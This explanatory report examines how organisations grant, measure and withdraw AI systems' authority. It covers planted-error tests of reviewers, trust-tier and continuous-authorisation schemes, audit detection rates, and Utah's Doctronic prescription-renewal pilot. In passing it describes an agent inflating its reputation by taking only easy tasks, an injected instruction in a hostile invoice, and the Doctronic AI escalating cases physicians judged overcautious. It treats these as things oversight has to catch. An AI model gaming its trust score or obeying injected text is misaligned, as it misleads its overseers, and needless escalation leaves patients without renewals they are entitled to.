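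Staff chose when to use a draft and may have picked the easier replies, so the 7% could overstate the benefit. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used the draft for 58% of messages but saved little time overall, because the extra time they spent reading offset the time they saved writing.

Saving only 24 seconds per reply leaves little time for careful checking. If staff at the New York health system checked drafts as loosely as the physicians in Biro's study, another half-minute on each reply might have prevented some errors, but it would have taken more time than the drafts saved. An organisation that introduces drafts to save time and then sets speed targets is likely to save that time through weaker review.

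The insurer should therefore measure review time and catch rate together. If handlers start checking summaries in half the time, the insurer can't tell from review time alone whether they have become more skilled or have stopped opening the file.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The insurer can test how well its handlers review summaries by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the handlers correct. This is the most direct way to replace its assumed 60% with a real figure. Biro and colleagues and Anthropic used this method to measure review, so their studies do not show whether planting errors also makes reviewers more alert.

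The insurer would need to plant a fair number of errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If handlers caught 12 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. To narrow that range to about ten percentage points either side of 60%, the insurer would need around 92 errors. If it altered one summary in 50, it would need 4,600 summaries to plant that many.

Planting errors more often would show sooner how well reviewers catch them, but it could also overstate their success. In the Pakistani study, half the recommendations that one group saw contained planted errors, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Reviewers who see mistakes that often have reason to be suspicious. Real mistakes may be much rarer, and handlers may catch a smaller share of them.

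The insurer should plant the kinds of error that matter most, including missing letters, wrong dates and hints about whether to pay. It should report how often handlers catch each kind, because a handler who corrects every wrong date may still overlook every missing letter. The software must restore the correct summary before the handler makes a final decision, so the test cannot affect a real claim.

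### Ways to improve review

**A second reviewer** may help. In the study of dictated notes, doctors removed about half of the significant errors that transcriptionists had left. If two reviewers each catch a third of the errors independently, together they will catch 56%. Only a quarter of the physicians in Biro's study questioned the reply about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis, so there would be a 44% chance that at least one of two physicians checking independently would question it. Both figures would be lower if the two reviewers check in the same way and miss the same errors, or if the second checks less carefully because someone else has already looked.

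Software can be the second reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the software allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the software blocked in this comparison. Dangerous commands are probably easier for software to recognise than a missing letter in a claim file. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

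The randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

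This trial is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers randomly assigned physicians to the remedy and used deliberately wrong advice. They tested the general warning and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which one produced the effect. At the insurer, a light would have to rate the reliability of the summary, not the merits of the claim, and handlers could easily confuse the two.

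**Deciding before seeing the model's answer** should reduce anchoring, but the evidence is thin. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. This supports using the advice but does not clearly favour either order. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgments separately, but describes the idea as untested. The physicians who gave up correct answers 35% of the time show that having one's own view is only partial protection.

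A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's advice has to read the whole file, which would defeat the purpose of a summary. Deciding first makes more sense for denials, where California law already requires a professional to consider the patient's clinical history. The insurer would also have a record of every decision that changed after the reviewer saw the advice. If reviewers regularly changed from paying to denying and appeals later overturned those denials, the insurer would know that the advice was doing harm.

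**Limits on review volume** might help, since the catch rate in Anthropic's study fell from 17% to 5% as sessions went on, but the study did not test a limit. A limit alone might achieve little, because testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The physicians in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the errors in a set of only 18 drafts.

Removing pointless approvals would probably reduce volume better than giving each handler a daily quota. The insurer already sends acknowledgement letters unchecked, and it could produce summaries only when a handler asks for one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who similarly lets the agent write his own code without asking for approval but checks its reviews of other people's code before they go out.

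Training, explanations and guidelines are popular, but the evidence for them is weaker. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the losses in the Pakistani trial. *From model failure to system harm* summarises an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), AI-written research guidelines did not help people judge a model's answers to specialist questions, and in the first round the people with guidelines did worse than those without.

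A simple warning may be more effective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people about an AI's errors reduced the bias they picked up from it, but the participants were 175 students classifying tissue samples for a fictitious disease.

The invented insurer could plant errors in summaries to measure how many its handlers catch now, then add an automated check and measure again. It should give handlers time to open the file, and include that time in the cost of the permission. If they still caught only a third of the missing documents, the insurer could no longer rely on "checked every time" as a safeguard, and would have to narrow what handlers use summaries for.

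## Raising, lowering and withdrawing authority

If handlers caught too few errors in summaries, the hypothetical insurer would have to demote the assistant by cutting back a permission already granted. Good results could justify a promotion, which gives the assistant more autonomy on a task. The insurer should write down what evidence will lead to each change before it has any results, so that nobody can choose the standard to fit them.

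### One score for the whole agent

AWS has published a scheme that changes an agent's authority automatically. The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions, using a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). An agent scores well on safety if it stays within limits and uses only permitted tools, on consistency if it uses its tools in the usual pattern, on compliance if it reasons before acting and respects its guardrails, and on efficiency if it avoids needless retries.

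| Tier | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter | Demotion if the score falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | Read and list | None | – |
| T2, supervised | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3, trusted | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4, autonomous | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

Every new agent starts in T1 whatever its test results, and it is promoted only after its score stays above the entry mark for a higher tier for a whole window of 50 actions. Demotion is immediate, but the mark for losing a tier is five points below the mark for entering it, which stops an agent near the boundary from repeatedly moving up and down. Safety also has a separate minimum score, so an agent that behaves dangerously loses its tier even if its other results are excellent.

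The software plants test cases with known correct behaviour in a small share of live traffic. It checks which tools the agent called and in what order, and keeps these results out of the ordinary figures. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

This is a vendor's design pattern without reported outcomes, so nobody can tell whether agents in the top tier make fewer serious mistakes than agents on probation.

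The design has a particular weakness for an organisation that grants authority task by task. Suppose the insurer let the assistant recommend denials, and that these made up 300 of its 12,300 outputs a month. A window of 50 outputs would contain about 1.2 denials on average, and nearly three windows in ten would contain none. If the assistant got every denial wrong and everything else right, its accuracy would be 12,000 out of 12,300, or 97.6%. With 97 on each of the other four dimensions, its score would be

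0.25 × 97.6 + 0.75 × 97 = 97.15

That is enough for the top tier. Results vary between windows, but with 97 on the other dimensions, the assistant could enter T4 with up to three errors in 50. It would then lose the tier only if 14 or more denials fell in one window.

The safety floor would not help, because a wrong recommendation breaks no rule about tools or limits. Even if reviewers rejected every wrong denial, they would reject only 2.4% of all outputs, and the safety score could still be as high as 97.6. The planted cases would not reveal the problem either, because the assistant would call the same tools in the same order whether its advice was right or wrong. Changing the weights would not help, since the assistant would score 97.6 even if accuracy counted for 100% of the score.

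Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The insurer's assistant would gain an inflated reputation without choosing its tasks, because letters and summaries would outnumber denials forty to one.

### A record for each permission

The remedy is to keep a separate record for each permission. The assistant's accuracy would be zero on a record that contained only denials, and a reviewer would notice within days.

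Within each record, the insurer should keep the behaviours separate, as in its tests, and can then require a pass on each. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for checking the results of agent tests, counts a result as trusted only if regrading confirms it, the values in the answer have support, nobody has confirmed that the answer contains a false claim, and repeated runs agree. For denials, the insurer could likewise require passes on errors, omissions and calibration, without letting a strong result on one offset a weak result on another.

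When each task has a separate record, evidence on rare tasks builds up slowly. If qualified reviewers graded all 300 denials a month, collecting the 448 clean cases required by the break-even calculation would take about six weeks. If they graded one in ten, it would take 15 months. If 2% of the denials concerned experimental therapies, collecting 448 clean cases of that kind would take more than six years, even if reviewers graded every one. The insurer can shorten the wait by testing on closed claims. For the rarest cases, a person may always have to do the work.

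It should not fill the gap with good results from letters, because a success is evidence only for the task that produced it.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a scheme that keeps a record for each skill. An agent moves up a tier on one skill when people correct its work less often than they did three measurement windows earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed limit, and a person records their approval. Where a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also pass it. The agent is demoted automatically if the correction rate rises too high or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

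Under the first condition, an assistant that needed no corrections in either window cannot move up, because it has not improved. A bigger problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that corrections also become rarer when reviewers stop checking. Suppose 6% of the insurer's summaries contain an error. Handlers who catch 60% of errors will correct 3.6% of summaries. If they tire and catch only 20%, they will correct 1.2%, and the assistant will seem to have become three times as reliable. Dividing the correction rate by the catch rate gives 6% both times, so the insurer needs a recent catch rate, measured with planted errors, before it promotes anything. Weber and Taneja also recommend planted checks.

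Their pilot did not test promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge, and both authors work for the company Pheo. But one result supports keeping scores separate. When requests moved to an unfamiliar topic, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, while the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770.

### Expiry dates and triggers

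Someone also has to review these records. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* gives every grant an expiry date and a list of triggers, events that reopen the decision sooner. In one of its sample rows, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after an analyst approves. Two wrong disconnections in a quarter are a reason to keep that rule, while three months of accurate disconnections are a reason to let the agent act alone, though only on high-confidence detections and on no more than five workstations per incident.

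When a row expires, any autonomy above L2 drops to L2, so a person has to approve each action until the accountable person renews the grant. The extra work is meant to give her a reason to decide promptly. She must base the renewal on the AI's recent record, and the expiry date becomes a formality if she keeps renewing grants without recording any evidence.

Grants at L2 or below keep their level after they expire. This makes sense for actions, because a person already approves or performs each one, but it means that expiry doesn't restrict advice. The insurer's letters would go back to needing approval, while its summaries, at L1, would continue as before. The insurer should have the software refuse requests for summaries, and for recommendations if it ever allowed them, once the grant has expired.

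"A quarter of accurate isolations" also does not specify how many cases the agent must handle. If the agent disconnected 20 computers in that quarter without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, by the bound used earlier for test cases. The insurer should therefore require a minimum number of cases for promotion, as well as a period.

The Matrix distinguishes demotion from rollback, which undoes a single action. After a serious failure, the insurer will usually need both. If an audit finds that the assistant misreads an exclusion clause, demoting the assistant protects future claimants. The insurer must also reopen the claims that handlers decided using the assistant's summaries, going back at least to the last audit that covered the clause.

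### Evidence that no longer applies

Something important may change months before an expiry date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes adjusting authority as soon as the evidence behind it weakens. Under this proposal, called ACCA, a test result can support a grant of authority only if it is both valid and applicable. It is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if present conditions match those the test assumed.

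Suppose the insurer tested the assistant's recommendations on 448 claims and then rewrote its exclusion for experimental therapies. The results would still be valid, since the assistant is the same and the grading was sound, but they would not apply to claims under the new wording.

Under ACCA, software works out which evidence currently counts and what that evidence shows about the agent, for example that the agent reads exclusions accurately. The software then sets the agent's authority by applying the organisation's policy to those conclusions. It can raise or lower the agent's authority, but cannot raise it above a ceiling that the organisation has set separately.

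ACCA also rejects out-of-date approvals. A counter goes up whenever the agent's authority changes, and each approval carries the counter's value from when it was given. If an approval numbered 41 reaches the gateway when the counter is at 42, the gateway rejects it. At the insurer, a handler might approve a letter in the afternoon for the software to send overnight. If the insurer lowered the permission at five o'clock, the letter would need a new decision.

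Shajari tested a prototype in trading software connected to a simulated broker. At first the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved into conditions that the evidence did not cover, the software reduced the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose orders. It restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which had no bearing on the evidence, did not affect the agent's authority. In another test, the gateway blocked an order that predated a cut in the agent's authority, so the broker never received it.

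One test applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy ended live trading and set a limit of $1,000, while the more tolerant one allowed live trading up to $5,000. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept, because evidence alone doesn't determine how much authority is right.

The tests covered a single field, and the scenarios came from the same research effort as the system. The results show that the prototype follows its rules, but not that it prevents harm. The tests included the loss and recovery of authority but no promotion from a low starting level. ACCA also cannot respond to a change that nobody reports to it, and people have to specify in advance which evidence depends on which conditions.

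The insurer can apply the idea without this software by recording the conditions that each permission depends on and reconsidering the permission when one of them changes.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything measured on the old version | Rerun every test, with a person approving letters until the new version passes |
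| New prompt | Results for each task that uses the prompt | Rerun the tests for those tasks |
| New tool | Tests of scope and hidden instructions | Rerun them, including attempts to misuse the tool |
| New group of users | The catch rate | Plant errors in the new group's work |
| New type of case | The error rate, for that type | Send those cases to a person until it has tested enough of them |

A new prompt is a reason to retest a model, even if the change looks trivial. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), includes sensitivity to small changes in a prompt's wording among the ways language models are unreliable. AWS reruns its tests after any change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the new version if the agent makes a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack.

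Software cannot start a retest as easily when the users or cases change as when the model, prompt or tools do. For example, if managers begin to rely on summaries that the assistant writes for handlers, they may never open the file. The insurer would have to find this out from its access logs or by asking.

Retesting takes less work than the first round because the right answers already exist. Software can compare 448 new recommendations with the agreed decisions in minutes, though people will still have to grade the new summaries. The insurer should also keep some unused cases for later tests, since staff might adjust the prompt until the assistant passes the familiar ones.

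### What an audit can detect

A trigger such as "two wrong letters in a quarter" works only if somebody sees the wrong letters. Suppose staff check a random share s of the assistant's outputs and notice every error in the ones they check. Each error has a chance of 1 − s of escaping the sample, so if the assistant makes k errors, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − s)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which means

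k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

If staff check 10% of outputs, the result is 28.4, so the assistant must make 29 errors. If they notice only 60% of the errors in the outputs they check, s falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and the required number of errors rises to 49.

| Share of outputs checked | Errors needed if staff notice every one they check | Errors needed if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
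| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 |

These numbers do not depend on how many outputs the assistant produces, which affects only how long the errors take to build up. A trigger that requires two observed errors is slower still. With 10% of outputs checked, the assistant must make 46 errors for a 95% chance that staff see two, even if they notice every error in the outputs they check.

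At the insurer's hypothetical cost of $50 each, 29 wrong letters do $1,450 of harm, and some recipients will complain before the audit finds anything. The same number of wrongful denials would cost $435,000. Auditing one output in ten is therefore a reasonable safeguard for letters but a very poor one for denials, which need a check before they take effect.

The insurer can use the same staff time better by checking more letters when errors are more likely. It might audit half of all letters in the week after a model update, then return to 10%. It should choose the letters at random within each period, because staff who pick letters for convenience may leave out the awkward cases.

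### Who may raise a permission

Several of these proposals let software reduce an agent's authority but require a person to increase it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an automated component that learns from the decisions of the person responsible for an agent. The component may narrow the agent's authority, escalate a case or require another approval. Only an authorised amendment can widen that authority. If the component makes a mistake, it may fail to stop something, but it cannot permit an act that the rules forbid.

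The Matrix also requires a person to approve each promotion, as do Weber and Taneja. AWS's published promotion rules rely on the score and do not mention a person's approval. An insurer that adopted the AWS design should add that requirement.

A weakness of automatic demotion is that an outsider may be able to trigger it. Shajari describes attacks in which someone supplies evidence that seems to count against an agent, so that it keeps losing authority. In AWS's design, an agent loses its tier as soon as the software detects an injected instruction. At the insurer, one hostile invoice could leave thousands of letters waiting for approval. Isolating the invoice, as in the earlier example, is a better first response. A demotion makes sense if the assistant followed the instruction, or if similar attacks keep arriving.

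The person who signs promotions will probably feel more pressure to expand authority than to restrict it. Reviewing 300 denial recommendations a month at $60 each would cost $18,000, which would appear in the claims department's budget. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 60%, those reviews would prevent $27,000 of harm. Much of that harm would otherwise fall on patients, so the benefit would not appear in any budget.

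The insurer could require a second signature from someone who gains nothing from the saving, such as the head of complaints. It should also record failed attempts to promote the assistant. Otherwise a manager can keep asking for new tests until the assistant passes by luck.

### The model as an apprentice

Raising an AI model's autonomy in steps resembles the way hospitals train doctors. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* describes how medical students first observe, then work under direct supervision, then under looser supervision, and finally alone. It argues that the same logic should apply to AI because competence depends on context. A student may be trusted to take a patient's history in one clinic but need close supervision in another.

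Eric Bressman and co-authors have proposed licensing clinical AI much as the United States licenses physicians and nurse practitioners, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* explains how this could work for a model that provides primary care in a rural clinic. The model would first have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination. It would then work under supervision while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence would cover a defined scope and need renewal every year or two. For example, the model might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

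Like a permission, a licence of this kind has limits, a supervised record and an expiry date. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object to the underlying comparison between agents and people. They argue that an employer who gives a reliable employee wider duties relies on her character, which helps her act well in new situations. An agent's record shows only how it performs under the conditions it has worked in, so its authority should stay within those conditions.

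Their second objection is that an agent cannot be held answerable. They argue that calling it responsible for a mistake leaves nobody to bear the blame, so they want a named person to answer for every output. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and does not depend on whether AI systems have an inner life.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that engineers can predict software's reliability from its past performance, so they do not object to using the assistant's good record on letters to justify giving it more autonomy on letters. The disagreement matters when someone proposes a new task. A trainee who is careful with letters will probably be careful with denials too, and her manager can reasonably take that into account. The objection is persuasive for the assistant, because the quality of its letters is almost no evidence of how well it will handle denials.

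The comparison also assumes that an apprentice learns from her work. The weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed, so it does not improve with experience. Weber and Taneja would store people's corrections for the agent to consult, and might later use them to retrain the model. But the old test results may not apply to a retrained model, so the insurer has to test it again each time.

Accountability is harder to arrange. A model has no livelihood to lose when its authority is withdrawn, as a doctor does when she loses her licence, so any deterrent has to act on people. Medical Dialogues reports that Bressman and co-authors propose holding the supervising clinician and the institution liable for restricted or high-risk functions. Under the proposal, developers would assume responsibility, including for malpractice, when their models have some autonomy in lower-risk functions. *A Futures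 Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not make clear who is accountable when an AI-supported action contributes to a patient's harm.

Until the rules are clearer, the insurer should not count on its model's developer to share the liability for a wrongful denial. Each permission must name an accountable person who has the power to lower it and the time to read its record. If that person leaves and nobody takes over the post, the insurer should withdraw the permission.

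## Prescription renewals in Utah: authority granted in stages

An AI system has handled prescription renewals in Utah since the winter of 2025–26, a task that state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a start-up that offers free chatbot health advice and $39 video visits with doctors online. Utah planned from the outset to reduce doctors' review in stages. The state has published the contract, some early results and part of the argument about them.

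Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test AI under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, it is the final version, since all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, provided the company follows the agreed procedure. The agreement lasts twelve months and can be extended once by up to twelve more, and either the office or the company can end it at any time.

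### What the system may do

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192 and a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a patient's treatment or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The system checks that the name matches and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and what else she takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies and new illnesses, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she needs. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or escalates the case. The patient can ask for a doctor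 at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to a Doctronic physician.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

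The signed agreement counts 250 patients across all drugs and requires doctors to review every decision in phase two, but press accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also described a separate count for each group. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase two. Doctronic may have chosen a stricter count than the agreement requires, and the office's director can amend the procedure in writing.

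The two ways of counting give very different amounts of evidence. The list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so the press version would mean 2,250 reviews. The agreement's 250 patients average 1.3 per drug, although some patients will renew several drugs, and common drugs will come up far more often than rare ones. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots. If requests were spread evenly, six or seven patients would be renewing one of these five, and even zero errors among them could not rule out an error rate of one in three.

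The biggest increase in the AI's autonomy comes with patient 251, when it starts to issue prescriptions without a doctor reviewing them first. This is a move from L2 to L3 in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*. Phase three changes only how many of those prescriptions a doctor reviews later, though a sample of 5–10% would miss most errors.

The agreement lists several benchmarks for phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for any of them. It is unclear whether the AI could move to phase two if, for example, physicians agreed with it 91% of the time. Utah could have set a maximum number of serious errors in advance, even if it did not know what agreement rate to expect from a new kind of system.

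All 192 drugs also move through the phases together. The original list included melatonin, a sleep aid, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. A good record on melatonin would therefore have helped exempt flecainide from review. A single score for all of the hypothetical insurer's tasks has the same weakness.

### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 telehealth urgent-care consultations. The AI and the clinicians agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-authored the study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* notes that the study had no independent review. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely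 and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, which includes the AI office.

Deciding whether to renew a prescription differs from urgent care, where the clinician has to diagnose a new complaint and decide how to treat it. With a renewal, a doctor has already chosen the drug, and the main danger is that something has changed since then. The patient's kidneys may be failing, or she may be pregnant. A system could be excellent at identifying sore throats and still miss such changes.

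State officials blurred this distinction. Melanie Hall, a spokesperson for the department, told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases. Judging by the number, she was probably referring to the urgent-care study. If so, her description was misleading.

The 99.2% agreement on treatment is hard to interpret, even as evidence about urgent care. The AI and the clinicians differed on the diagnosis in 95 of the 500 cases but on the treatment in only four, so at least 91 patients had matching plans despite different diagnoses. This may be because many minor infections need the same rest and fluids, but the researchers may also have defined a matching plan loosely.

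Eric Bressman, one of the physicians who want to license clinical AI much like doctors, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. In his view, the state was mostly taking the company's word. Doctronic could have gathered such data at no risk to patients by testing the system on old renewal requests.

### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare adds that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal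 appropriate in 97% of cases.

The percentages work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second found the renewal appropriate | 4.3 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found it appropriate on the information available | 2.2 |
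| Escalated | The doctor agreed that it should | 19.3 |
| Escalated | The doctor thought it overcautious | 8.7 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither outlet gives the number of cases. If the agreement's limit still applied, the results covered at most 250 patients. The small share of renewals that neither doctor accepted is hard to interpret without the number of cases. For example, three such renewals in 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%.

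The 91% agreement rate from the first doctors' reviews is a better summary than the 97% rate that includes second opinions. Second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. If the state had counted only renewals that both doctors accepted, the rate would have been at most 91%. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, claims that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The published percentages cannot confirm this, because they don't show how often a second doctor would have disputed renewals that the first approved.

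A disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous mistake, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may well approve the renewal once she sees the result. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk of the disputed cases on a published scale, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

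A more basic limitation of these results is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the reviewer would see a history with no sign of a problem. The reviewers may also have relied too heavily on the AI's recommendation, as physicians did in several of the experiments described earlier. The results also did not show what happened to patients afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, argues that agreement between the AI and physicians measures whether the system followed the protocol, not whether it prevents harm from drugs over time.

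A wrong refusal can also hurt patients. The office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious, or nearly nine of every 100 requests. The office welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

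Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the May figures will describe an older version. The agreement provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes, but it doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count of reviewed patients after a change. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law and policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption and doesn't face the same scrutiny again.

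### Narrowing authority drug by drug

In a 6 May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed stricter terms for some of the drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs, and the office had consulted clinical experts.

| Drug | What it treats or prevents | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
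| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Blood clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate any "yes"; limit the first refill to 30 days; require current laboratory values, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that |
| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Inflammation | Never renew a short, tapering course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
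| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These changes come close to giving each drug its own permission. The AI can no longer renew flecainide, because doing so could seriously endanger a patient whose condition has changed. It can still renew blood thinners, but within narrower limits and with more reasons to escalate. Its authority over melatonin is unchanged. The office made the changes before any serious injury had been reported, so it was acting on how much harm a mistake could do.

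The office did not name ticagrelor, another clot-preventing drug on the original list, although it also raises the risk of bleeding. It is also unclear exactly which drugs the state removed. The slides for the Board mention one, which would fit Fierce Healthcare's count of 191, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the state removed several.

The office also rejected a strict requirement that Doctronic obtain each patient's medical record, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic advise patients to share their record or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

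One of its arguments for this was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. That argument was too strong, because the same memorandum makes laboratory results, the most important part of the record for blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a condition for renewing them. The weaker rule is easier to defend for an allergy tablet.

### Objections and replies

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and interactions. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Board, gave The Philadelphia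 Inquirer the example of someone on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it went out, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plans before launch, that Doctronic reported every month, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the Board to examine the data with them.

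That is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension but not to the Board's main objection, because physician approval is the safeguard that ends after phase one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to pilots designed this way because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

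The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the Board's standard too. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little time to look at recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber. A system that goes through the same safety questions every time might well do better than a hurried doctor. But the office acknowledged in its memorandum that a pharmacist may know the customer, and it conceded that incomplete information is most dangerous in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles. A comparison of the AI's errors with those of doctors working through a queue would do more to settle the dispute than rates of agreement, but nobody has published one.

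Mello thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In her article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she acknowledges that providers are scarce and that costs can keep patients from renewing. She objected to the thin evidence before launch and the lack of plans to evaluate the pilot independently or publish Doctronic's own findings. She also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care, an opportunity that automatic renewal would remove.

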